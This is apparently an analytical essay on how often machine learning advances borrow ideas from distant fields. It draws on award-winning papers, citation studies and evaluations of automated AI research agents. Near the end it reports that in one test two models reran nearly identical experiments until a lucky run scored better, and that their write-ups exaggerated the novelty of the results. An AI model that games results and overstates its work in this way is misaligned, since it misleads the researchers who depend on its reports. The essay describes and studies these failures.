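| ICML 2024 | DeCAF | None | Home-grown | – | Reused a trained image network for new tasks |
| ICML 2025 | Batch normalization | None | Home-grown | – | Fixed a problem in training deep networks |
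| ICML 2026 | Asynchronous deep reinforcement learning | None | Home-grown | – | Ran many learners in parallel |
| NeurIPS 2017 | Random features* | Fourier analysis | Shared tool | – | Used general mathematics to avoid a slow computation |
| NeurIPS 2018 | Tradeoffs of large-scale learning* | Optimization theory | Direct import | Near | Added known convergence rates to learning theory |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Dual averaging | Nesterov's method | Direct import | Near | Extended it to learning from random examples |
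| NeurIPS 2020 | Hogwild! | Parallel computing | Direct import | Near | Let processors change shared weights without waiting |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Online topic models* | Stochastic approximation | Direct import | Near | Fit an existing model from small batches of text |
| NeurIPS 2022 | AlexNet, the 2012 image network* | None | Home-grown | – | Trained a larger network on graphics processors |
| NeurIPS 2023 | word2vec* | None | Home-grown | – | Simplified earlier word-prediction networks |
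| NeurIPS 2024 | Generative adversarial networks* | Game theory | Loose inspiration | Far | Treated training as a contest between two networks |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Sequence-to-sequence learning | None | Home-grown | – | Had one network read a sentence and another write |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Faster R-CNN | None | Home-grown | – | Removed a bottleneck in object detectors |
| ICLR 2024 | Variational autoencoder* | Variational inference | Direct import | Near | Trained networks with a method for approximating probabilities |
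| ICLR 2025 | Adam* | None | Home-grown | – | Combined features of earlier optimizers |
| ICLR 2026 | DCGAN | None | Home-grown | – | Made a convolutional adversarial network that trained reliably |
| ICLR 2026 | DDPG | None | Home-grown | – | Combined reinforcement learning methods for continuous movement |

The strict total counts only direct imports from far fields and is 1 of 24 papers, or 4%. The broad total adds near fields and loose inspiration and is 11 of 24, or 46%. If the papers were a random sample of major advances, the 95% intervals would be 1% to 20% for the strict share and 28% to 65% for the broad share. These intervals account for sampling error, but not for coding mistakes or a skewed list of papers.

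The only strict import comes from a 2011 paper by Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh. Ordinary gradient descent ends with a single set of weights. Welling and Teh added random noise at each step, as in Langevin's equation for the motion of a jostled particle, so that the program keeps moving among plausible sets of weights and visits the more probable ones more often. Statisticians had been using Langevin's equation for sampling since the 1990s, so this import could instead be coded as a near one.

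### Moving the doubtful cases

Several codes depend on how far back one traces a method. The variational autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few random quantities and learns to reconstruct the input from them. ICLR (2024) credited it with joining deep learning to mean-field variational inference. Mean-field methods began in the physics of magnets, where they replace the pull of many neighboring atoms with an average. But machine learning researchers had used variational methods since the 1990s, so the autoencoder paper could be coded as a far import, a near one or home-grown. The code for the 2010 paper on topic models, which find recurring themes in large collections of text, depends on the same choice.

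Dictionary learning, which describes each image as a combination of a few learned patterns, is a similar case. *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* lists among its predecessors a 1997 method by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, vision scientists who were trying to explain cells in the visual cortex. The paper won its award for a faster way to learn the patterns, and that method came from statistics and optimization.

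Generative adversarial networks are described in the language of a two-player game. Someone classifying advances generously could count their formula as a direct import from game theory, but a skeptic could object that any quantity one program raises and another lowers can be described as a game.

| Rule | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 4% |
| Strict, doubtful cases decided against borrowing | 0 | 0% |
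| Strict, doubtful cases decided for borrowing | 5 | 21% |
| Broad | 11 | 46% |
| Broad, doubtful cases decided against borrowing | 5 | 21% |
| Broad, doubtful cases decided for borrowing | 16 | 67% |
| Any ancestor in a far field | 17 | 71% |

The last row drops the rule about each paper's own step and counts every method that depends on a far field, however far back. All twelve neural network papers qualify through the theory of nerve cells. The Go paper qualifies through temporal-difference learning, and four others also qualify. Depending on the rule, these 24 papers can therefore support either the claim that machine learning owes most of its advances to distant sciences or the claim that it almost never borrows from them. A forecast needs to separate ideas the field already has from ideas it would still need to bring in.

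Borrowing was also more common among the older papers. By the broad rule, 7 of the 10 papers from 2007 to 2011 were imports, compared with 4 of the 14 from 2012 to 2016. With so few papers, the gap could be chance. A plausible explanation is that many of the older papers fit statistical models to large amounts of data, a problem for which optimization experts and statisticians already had methods, while most of the later ones improved deep networks. Some later papers also borrowed indirectly, by using earlier imports. For example, the asynchronous learners in a 2016 paper updated their shared weights in the style of Hogwild!, which had taken the idea from parallel computing in 2011.

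### Biases in the list

Each conference usually gives its award to one paper a year, however good the year was. The 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models appeared at ICML, but the 2025 award went to the batch normalization paper. According to ICML's *Test of Time Award*, the honorable mentions went to a reinforcement learning method and to normalizing flows, which turn a simple probability distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. If the committee had chosen the diffusion paper, the strict total would have doubled to 8%.

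The list also ends in 2016, before the transformer, learning from human preferences and the diffusion models that made good images. It leaves out journals and specialist conferences, where backpropagation, dropout and residual connections appeared. ACL (2026), the main organization for language processing, honored three papers from 2016 that show what else is missing. One adapted byte-pair encoding from file compression. Another introduced SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 reading questions for testing language programs. The third labeled hateful posts on Twitter using criteria from critical race theory, a field far from computer science.

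An advance can also be influential without staying in use. ICLR (2026) honored DCGAN as a key step in founding the field of image generation, while noting that researchers had since moved from adversarial networks to diffusion models. A list of methods in current use would omit DCGAN.

Scientific prizes favor imported ideas much more than the conferences do. The Nobel committee for physics can honor machine learning only for its connection to physics, and the Turing Award citation for Barto and Sutton mentions psychology and control theory. Counting only the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and the 2024 Turing Award would give an imported share of 100%.

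People usually tell the story of an idea's origin after it has succeeded, and they add to it as they retell it, as happened with dropout. Borrowed names also mislead. DDPG, which learns to control simulated robots, explored by adding random motion of a type that two physicists, George Uhlenbeck and Leonard Ornstein, described in 1930. The equation is a direct import, but it was not needed, since later researchers found that plain random noise worked as well. Someone classifying advances by whether they used physicists' names would still have counted DDPG in the strict total.

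The codes also come from a single reading of each paper. A second coder would almost certainly change some rows of the table, just as the judges in Shen and colleagues' test disagreed about the depth of analogies. The range from 21% to 67% is a better guide to the broad share than the figure of 46%.

### How often borrowing fails

The table covers only award-winning work, so it cannot show how often imported ideas succeed. Many imports have disappointed. Hierarchical temporal memory, modeled closely on the brain's cortex, never competed with ordinary deep networks on the main benchmarks. Capsule networks, which Hinton and his colleagues introduced in 2017 with groups of neurons partly inspired by the cortex, attracted great interest and then faded. Optimization researchers have published dozens of methods named after ants, bees, wolves and other animals. In 2010 Dennis Weyland showed that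 another popular method, modeled on musicians improvising a harmony, was a special case of an evolutionary method from decades earlier.

The useful comparison is between the share of winners that are imports and the share of all papers that are:

relative success = (imported share of winners) / (imported share of all papers).

The three conferences accepted roughly 5,000 papers in the years the list covers, so about 1 in 200 won. If 2% of the 5,000 were direct imports from far fields, their relative success would be 4.2 / 2, or about 2, meaning that their share of winners was about twice their share of accepted papers. If 10% were, it would be about 0.4. With so few winners, chance alone could change either figure several-fold.

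As a rough guide to the odds, more than 90% of papers in Uzzi and colleagues' citation data were not hits, whether or not they cited unusual pairs of journals. The failure rate must be higher among unpublished attempts, so a research system that tries ideas from distant fields would probably discard nearly all of them.

An advance that spreads slowly can also look like a failure. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008), Collobert and Weston trained one convolutional network to label parts of speech, names and the roles of words in a sentence. Facebook (2018) recalled that the paper took several years to become mainstream because it was so unlike other work on language. The method came from within machine learning and moved into a neighboring field. A count of successes in 2010 would have missed it, just as a count in 2018 would have missed diffusion models.

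### Weighting advances by their measured gains

The table counts Adam and the 2012 image network equally, although one may have mattered far more than the other. For language models, researchers have measured the gain from particular advances by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same error as an old one. If the old method needs computation *C* and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*.

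Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 in total between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced that gain. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one part at a time, such as its optimizer or its way of marking word order, with an older version. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying them together, including the gain from the transformer itself, predicted a factor of 21.7, but the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design used as the baseline.

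That design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network that was the usual choice for language before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. Error above the minimum that any model could reach fell in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the transformer and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at one error level to 29-fold at a lower one.

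Extending these curves to the computation that leading models used in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide the total. The transformer's 352-fold gain, for instance, gives it a share of log 352 / log 3,360 = 72%.

| Innovation | Gain | Share of log gain | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% | Home-grown |
| Better balance between weights and text | 3.7 | 16% | Home-grown |
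| All other innovations included | 2.6 | 12% | Mixed |

With this weighting, direct imports from distant fields contributed almost nothing. The broad share is at most 12%, and probably less, because the last row includes changes to normalization that came from within machine learning, as well as mixtures of experts, which built on statistics.

This result depends on how attention is classified. If it was loosely inspired by psychology instead of growing out of machine translation, the broad share rises from at most 12% to at most 84%. A standard measure of this concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 / (0.72² + 0.16² + 0.12²), or about 1.8. The weighted count therefore has about as much information as a list of two equally weighted advances, so an interval around it would be meaningless.

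The extrapolation is also long, since the largest training runs in the experiments used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation of a leading 2023 model. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the error at the small end fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of it. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with the transformer, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. But three estimates of the transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017 or slightly below are reasonably close: 77 from these experiments, 60 from Ho's group and 20 to 50 from a third team.

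The earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times 3,360. Even if that whole gap, and everything in the last row of the table, came from other fields, the broad share would be only 28%. But the gap may not be real. A 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill suggested that the earlier estimate could be about ten times too high, because newer methods tend to appear in models that also use more computation.

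Better training data may also explain some of the missing gains. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of the total, along with better ways of cutting text into tokens, because the published estimates were too uncertain. They cite a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and a coauthor titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If that is right, the transformer's share is smaller than 72%, but the imported share would not rise much, because methods for choosing and filtering text also come mostly from within machine learning. Tokenization would raise the imported share slightly, since byte-pair encoding would account for only about 6% of the enlarged total even if it produced all of the estimated 1.68-fold gain.

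The measure excludes anything that both models already had. An LSTM and a transformer are both neural networks trained by backpropagation, so comparing them does not show what neuroscience contributed to both. The measure also excludes time savings that do not reduce the number of calculations, such as those from FlashAttention, and everything that happens after the first stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues report one estimate that the step from ordinary to reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in training computation, although reasoning models use more computation for each answer. Reinforcement learning produced much of that step. The rule used for the 24 papers would classify it as an idea from within machine learning, because it had been part of the field for decades, while a historian would give part of the credit to psychology and control theory.

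All these gains are in efficiency, and the computation used for training grew even more over roughly the same decade. Ho's group estimated that computation contributed about seven orders of magnitude and better methods a little over four, so about 60% of the combined growth did not come from ideas about learning. Some of the added computation came from chips first designed for video games, and much of the rest came from companies spending more on each model.

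## What citation records show about borrowing over time

The list of award-winning papers is short and ends in 2016. Citation databases cover far more papers over several decades, so they can show whether AI researchers draw on other fields less than they used to. Some studies of these records found that AI research now relies less on other disciplines, while others concluded that it relies on them more.

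### The growing share of computer science

The most detailed evidence concerns natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined about 77,000 papers from the field's main archive, published between 1965 and 2022. These papers contain 3.1 million citations. A program sorted papers into 23 fields based on their titles and abstracts, with about 86% accuracy.

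Computer science received about 54% of the citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Among citations to other fields, the share going to linguistics fell the most, from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020, while the shares going to mathematics and psychology rose. Linguistics received only about 5% of all citations in 2020.

Wahle and colleagues summarized the spread of citations with a diversity index,

*D* = 1 − Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p<sub>f</sub>*<sup>2</sup>,

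where *p<sub>f</sub>* is the share of citations going to field *f*. The index is the chance that two citations drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, go to different fields. If a paper cites five works from computer science, three from linguistics and two from psychology, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If the split is eight, one and one, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34.

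According to the paper's abstract, the index for language research fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, 0.31 is the value for citations that language papers received. For the citations they made, the paper reports a fall of 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, which would leave the index near 0.42. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 83% share, because a field with 83% of the citations adds 0.69 to the sum of squared shares and so limits the index to 0.31 at most. Both versions show a clear decline. But when computer science receives 83% of the citations, the index contains little information beyond that share, because it can only range from 0.28, if all the other citations go to a single field, to 0.31, if they are spread evenly over the other 22.

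Some of this decline came from the field's ordinary growth. In 1980 only 5% of language papers' citations went to other language papers, partly because there were few to cite. By 2020 the figure was 40%, and in 2022 it matched the average rate at which the 23 fields cite themselves. But growth probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the average index across all fields rose by 0.08 over the same four decades.

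Before 2000, highly cited language papers tended to draw on a wider range of fields than other language papers. The difference had largely disappeared by the 2000s, and in the 2010s highly cited papers drew on a narrower range than the rest. One would expect this if the decade's largest advances, such as the transformer, came from within machine learning.

AI as a whole has moved in the same direction. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a large catalog of papers to trace AI's references from 1950 onward. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary of the work, Frank and colleagues also noted a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". Software assigned the catalog's field labels, so the surprising prominence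 of geography and art may partly reflect labeling errors. The move away from philosophy and psychology is easier to believe, because many early AI researchers were trying to reproduce human reasoning.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to study how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They link this narrowing to benchmarks, standard tests used to compare methods by score. They credit the narrowing with great achievements but also blame it for holding back work on explainability, ethical harms and environmental costs. The field turned inward while making rapid progress on its benchmarks, so a falling share of outside citations does not by itself show that progress was suffering.

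### A claim of growing reliance on other fields

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into five branches of AI, and wrote that reliance on external disciplines had grown. Their measure was Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*,

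where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of a paper's citations that go to subfield *k* in the OpenAlex catalog. With natural logarithms, the 5–3–2 split above has an entropy of 1.03 and the 8–1–1 split has 0.64. Machine learning papers averaged about 1.9, equivalent to citing 6.7 subfields equally. The other four branches averaged about 1.5, or 4.5 subfields.

These figures do not support the conclusion, because Li and colleagues describe the entropy as "largely unchanged over time". They also report that most branches now cite their own papers less, relative to what chance would predict. The ratio of actual to expected self-citations fell from 2.0 to 0.4 for general AI but rose from 4.1 to 6.2 for computer vision. This ratio only measures citations among the five branches, so it is not evidence about other disciplines.

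Entropy calculated this way also does not account for how closely related the cited fields are. A paper that cites artificial intelligence, computer vision, information systems and computer networks equally has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39, even though all four are part of computer science. Its score on Wahle's diversity index would be 0. Citations could therefore become concentrated in computer science, as Wahle and colleagues found, while entropy stayed level.

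The field labels are also a problem. In the comparison of AI with external fields, Li and colleagues report that computational mechanics, signal processing and aerospace engineering supply more than 40% of the input to computer vision. Computational mechanics is the simulation of physical systems, such as the stresses in a bridge. It probably appears on this list because OpenAlex files topics such as three-dimensional shape modeling under that heading, although vision researchers do use some of its mathematics.

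Li and colleagues attribute over 80% of web search's citations to computational mechanics and over 50% to information systems, which cannot both be shares of the same total. They suggest that search ranking methods depend on theories from computational mechanics, but computer scientists developed those methods for search engines.

Other labels are more plausible. About 30% of machine learning's citations go to a group that includes both statistics, a near field, and statistical physics, a distant one, so the figure can't be used to measure how much machine learning draws on physics. Li and colleagues found that the outside sources for language research were mostly linguistics, psychology and neuroscience. This is compatible with Wahle's results, where linguistics was also the largest source outside computer science.

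### Borders within AI

AI researchers cite neighboring areas of their own field less than one might expect. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined papers from 2015 to 2024 at major conferences on language, machine learning and vision. They built most of their data set by linking papers with similar text, which could exaggerate how separate the communities are, but they also checked the result against 138,049 actual citations among the papers.

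They divided the number of citations from one community to another by the number expected if authors had chosen papers at random. In 2022–2024, each community cited itself 2.0 to 2.3 times as often as chance would predict. Vision papers cited machine learning slightly more than expected, at 1.12, but cited language research at only 0.11. Multiplying these ratios by each community's share of the papers gives approximate percentages:

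| Citing papers | To language | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Machine learning | 16% | 65% | 20% |
| Vision | 5% | 32% | 64% |

These percentages leave out all other fields, and most of the papers' references, since the typical paper cited only four others in the collection. They also depend on where a paper appeared. Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation but presented it at NeurIPS, so when a vision researcher cites their paper, the citation counts as borrowing from machine learning.

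### Borrowing that authors describe

Another way to study borrowing, besides counting citations, is to look for papers whose authors say they combined ideas. For *CHIMERA*, Sternlicht and Hope (2025) had people mark such statements in 580 abstracts, trained a language model on the results, and ran it on AI papers from 2019 to 2024. They collected these examples to train models to suggest new combinations, but the collection is also a useful record of borrowing.

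They separated inspirations from blends. In an inspiration, an idea from one area prompts a solution in another. For example, one paper described robots that explore a building the way herding dogs drive sheep. A blend joins several concepts in one method.

| | Number found | Across disciplines | Share across disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirations | 9,578 | 5,182 | 54.1% |
| Blends | 18,586 | 1,792 | 9.6% |

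Inspirations made up about a third of all the combinations, but about three quarters of those that crossed disciplines. This fits the histories of individual methods, in which distant fields prompted the work more often than they supplied the finished method. Robotics researchers often took ideas from zoology, and language researchers often took them from cognitive science and psychology. Vision researchers drew more on language research than language researchers did on vision research, although vision papers seldom cite language conferences.

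A second language model judged about 81% of a sample of 2,000 extractions to be correct. That leaves many errors, but probably not enough to produce such a large difference between inspirations and blends. A more serious limitation is that the collection depends on what authors chose to put in their abstracts. The 2012 dropout paper mentions evolution only in its last paragraph, so this method would have missed the connection. Authors can also exaggerate. The collection includes a click-prediction program whose developers say it was inspired by a theory of consciousness, and the abstract alone cannot show how much the theory mattered.

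Sternlicht and Hope show that AI researchers still often report borrowing ideas from distant fields. But their figures cover only six years and include unsuccessful papers, so they can't establish whether such borrowing has become rarer or how often it leads to a major advance.

### What citations cannot show

The more successful an import is, the less often people cite its original source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Someone who uses a state-space layer today will probably cite the 2023 Mamba paper instead of Kalman's work from around 1960, so a database will record a citation to computer science. Similarly, Sohl-Dickstein and his coauthors cited Jarzynski's physics in their 2015 paper on diffusion models, but someone who builds an image generator now doesn't need to cite anything outside machine learning.

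A field that borrowed heavily and successfully would therefore seem more and more self-sufficient. Researchers could correct for this by tracing citations back through several generations. But if they went back far enough, they would find that almost every paper has an ancestor in a distant field, as 17 of the 24 award-winning papers do.

Citations can also suggest borrowing that did not happen. Wahle and colleagues think psychology's share rose because language researchers increasingly use psychological models of emotion and well-being in applications. Such citations are not evidence that psychology is supplying new ways to train a model.

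Jung and colleagues' filter removed about 91% of citations between unrelated topics, but nobody knows whether that proportion has been stable. Suppose that 9% of language researchers' outside citations reflected real borrowing in 1990. That year, 46 of every 100 citations went outside computer science, so about 4 would have reflected borrowing. By 2020, only 17 in 100 went outside. If 24% of those reflected borrowing, the rate of borrowing would not have changed.

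Even basic citation counts can be unreliable. Li and colleagues report that the transformer paper has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar but 6,466 in OpenAlex, which lists different versions of a paper separately. Elsewhere in the article, they give the OpenAlex count as 21,210. Errors like these matter less for comparisons within one database, unless they affect some fields or years more than others.

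### Decline or a change of source

Distant fields receive a smaller share of AI's citations than they used to. Wahle and colleagues show this in detail for language research, and Frank and colleagues found a similar shift in AI as a whole. Li and colleagues found that entropy stayed flat, which does not contradict this decline.

It is less clear that researchers borrow fewer methods from distant fields. The largest recorded drop was in citations to linguistics, which had contributed few of the components of today's language models. Earlier borrowing from another field may have caused some of this decline. Wahle and colleagues recount that researchers trained in electrical engineering brought statistical methods into language research in the 1980s. Programs that learned from data gradually replaced hand-written grammar rules, so researchers had less reason to cite linguists. Later papers on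 the statistical methods counted as computer science.

Between 1990 and 2020, the share of citations going outside computer science fell from 46% to 17%, but the number of such citations almost certainly rose. Total citations had to grow more than 2.7-fold for that to happen, and they almost certainly did, given how much the field expanded. The speed of progress may depend more on how many useful ideas arrive from other fields than on their share of the references.

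The evidence therefore suggests that researchers changed where they borrowed from more than they stopped borrowing. They took more from mathematics and computer science, while distant fields still provided inspiration. The award-winning papers do not fit this account neatly, because imports from near fields fell from 6 of the 10 older papers to 2 of the 14 later ones. But that list is small and stops in 2016, before several of the near-field imports in today's language models, including paged memory and Muon's matrix iteration.

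## How automated research systems choose what to try

Historians of machine learning have to use memoirs, citations and dates to work out how people chose their ideas. Automated research systems are easier to study because their developers decide in advance what the agents may read and change, and logs record the experiments. Researchers can therefore look for the steps at which a system could pick up or lose an idea from another field.

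Most systems follow the same loop. People set the goal in a written brief. An agent proposes a change, sometimes after searching the literature. It then writes the code and runs the experiment. A scorer grades the result, the system keeps or discards the change, and the agent proposes another. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, found this loop in several kinds of research on self-improving AI, and noted that people still set the goals, the tests and the budgets.

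### The brief

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described an early system that covered every step from the idea to a finished paper. People gave it one or two sample ideas, such as changing the batch size, and a template, a small program that already trained a working model. One of the three templates trained a diffusion model on points arranged in simple shapes. Whatever diffusion models took from thermodynamics was therefore in the program before the system started.

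In the run that Lu and colleagues examined most closely, the system split the denoising network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, and trained a small extra network to balance them. The error on the dinosaur dataset fell by 12.8%. Lu and colleagues suspected that the change worked because it resembled a mixture of experts, a design that came from machine learning itself. A system that starts from a diffusion program will probably improve that program and is much less likely to replace diffusion with another method.

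AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves almost any program whose output a computer can grade. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that users have to write a problem statement and an initial program, typically a naive solution, and that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid results. Experts can bring in outside knowledge when they set up the search. For instance, a physicist might start it from a method used in physics, but then the physicist has imported the idea rather than AlphaEvolve.

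### Search and proposal

The AI Scientist could search Semantic Scholar, a catalog that covers all the sciences. But when choosing ideas, it used the catalog only to discard those too similar to published work. The filter was loose, passing 49 of 51 ideas in the diffusion runs with the best of the four language models that Lu and colleagues tried. Ideas from other fields would probably have passed too, since a method that is old in physics can look new when applied to images.

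An agent that doesn't search the literature can still use what its language model learned in training. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes AlphaEvolve's creative changes to the algorithms, optimization research and mathematics that its model was trained on. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training a similar model without one of those subjects.

A model that has read widely can still propose a narrow range of ideas. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a single topic and found only about 200 distinct ones. But expert reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. An individual proposal can therefore look original even though the model repeats the same few hundred ideas. The agents that Wen and colleagues ran in parallel also converged on a few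 approaches until they received different starting directions.

Agents from different companies have different habits. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, a project that gave three agents three attempts at each of 13 areas of computer science and produced 117 papers. Of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 87% were empirical studies, while 79% of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code proposed a new method. All three agents wrote their experiments almost entirely in Python, even for research on operating systems, where C is the usual language. Each agent's habits evidently carried over across subjects. Running several companies' models together would widen the range of proposals, though perhaps only by adding a few more sets of habits.

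The agent then has to pick a proposal. Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, after experienced researchers had chosen the one they preferred in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimated that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. A system with this level of judgment could generate a good idea from a distant field and still fail to select it.

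### Code and experiments

Writing code has become the easiest step for these systems, but ideas close to the existing program are still easier to implement. An agent can test a new learning rate by changing one number. A method from another field is usually written as equations in that field's notation, and someone has to translate it, fit it to the data and tune it before it is useful. The AI Scientist retried a failed experiment up to four times and ran up to five rounds of experiments for each idea before writing the paper, so a method that needed a sixth round would have been reported with disappointing results.

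Longer runs ease this limit. Letting an agent devote more resources to an unfamiliar idea than to a routine one also helps, but it then needs some signal of when the extra resources are justified.

### Scoring and selection

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, grades the results. In 2025 the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14.

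Counting multiplications gives an exact score that does not depend on whether a method came from the same field or from another, such as signal processing. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the collection. Outside ideas are therefore at a disadvantage only if they take time to become competitive.

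AlphaEvolve has some protection against discarding unusual programs too early. It can divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately, or use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into types and keeps the best of each. A long program might then survive even if a short one scores higher. However, the types depend on features such as length and complexity, so this would protect an imported method only if it happened to differ from its rivals in one of those features. Developers could instead reserve places for programs based on different principles, if they could reliably recognize them.

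Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, of four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. The researchers used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The agents most often adjusted numerical settings, even though structural changes, efficiency improvements and the use of outside software were each more likely to raise the score. The result for outside software is doubtful because human labelers and the model did not agree well on that type.

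In the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting one. About 30% of the lines that agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. Much of the search therefore repeated earlier work, so agents could explore more without a larger budget.

Developers could replace a numerical score with a judge who recognizes promise, but automated judges are weak at this. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI reviewer on 200 human papers from one conference. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 out of 10 and rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers gave 6.54 and 5.02. If the AI scores are normally distributed with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

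The AI Scientist's reviewer may have been biased against papers that combined ideas. Lu and colleagues list ten selected papers with the reviewer's scores. The three that scored lowest, at 3 each, added an adversarial network to diffusion, used Q-learning to set a transformer's learning rate, and applied a theory of data compression to the way networks learn. Most of the papers that scored 5 adjusted a design or a training procedure. Ten papers are too few to establish a pattern, and those three may have been worse papers.

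### Results so far

The best results come from tasks with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. They designed eight tasks, which included selecting training data and training small language models. Either a model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out, with up to 40 hours of computation on one chip. The measure was

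multiplier = (computation the expert needs to reach a score) / (computation the model needs to reach it).

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a final result and a model matches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

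Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. *Tuned* submissions followed a known recipe, *composed* ones combined known parts, *modified* ones changed the structure of a part, and *invented* ones contained a part that was not in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented. Neither did any of the human experts' submissions, of which 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

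These categories are a poor measure of borrowing. Adding Langevin's equation from physics to gradient descent would count as "composed" or "modified", because the equation was already in the literature. However, the strongest submissions made no non-obvious adaptation from another domain, so Opus 5.5 beat the experts without importing anything surprising. This supports the view that narrow search is enough, at least for tasks of this size.

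Much of the advantage depended on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The models usually responded by building their own tests, as researchers must when nobody has defined success for them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested first had not seen the paper on that method, and each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently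 by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by luck, and their write-ups exaggerated the novelty of the results.

The human method combined reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Both were already familiar in machine learning, so the two models did not fail because they lacked ideas from physics or psychology. Newer models still could not fully match the human method, though they had probably seen the paper in training, and Fable 5 could not do so even when the testers gave it the text. An automated system could therefore receive the right idea from another field and still not get it to work.

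Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and no score to improve. One paper was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when the data in a table has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

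Both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then tested the most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data, got weak results and dropped them within ten hours. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110 hours. AI reviewers kept recommending rejection, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

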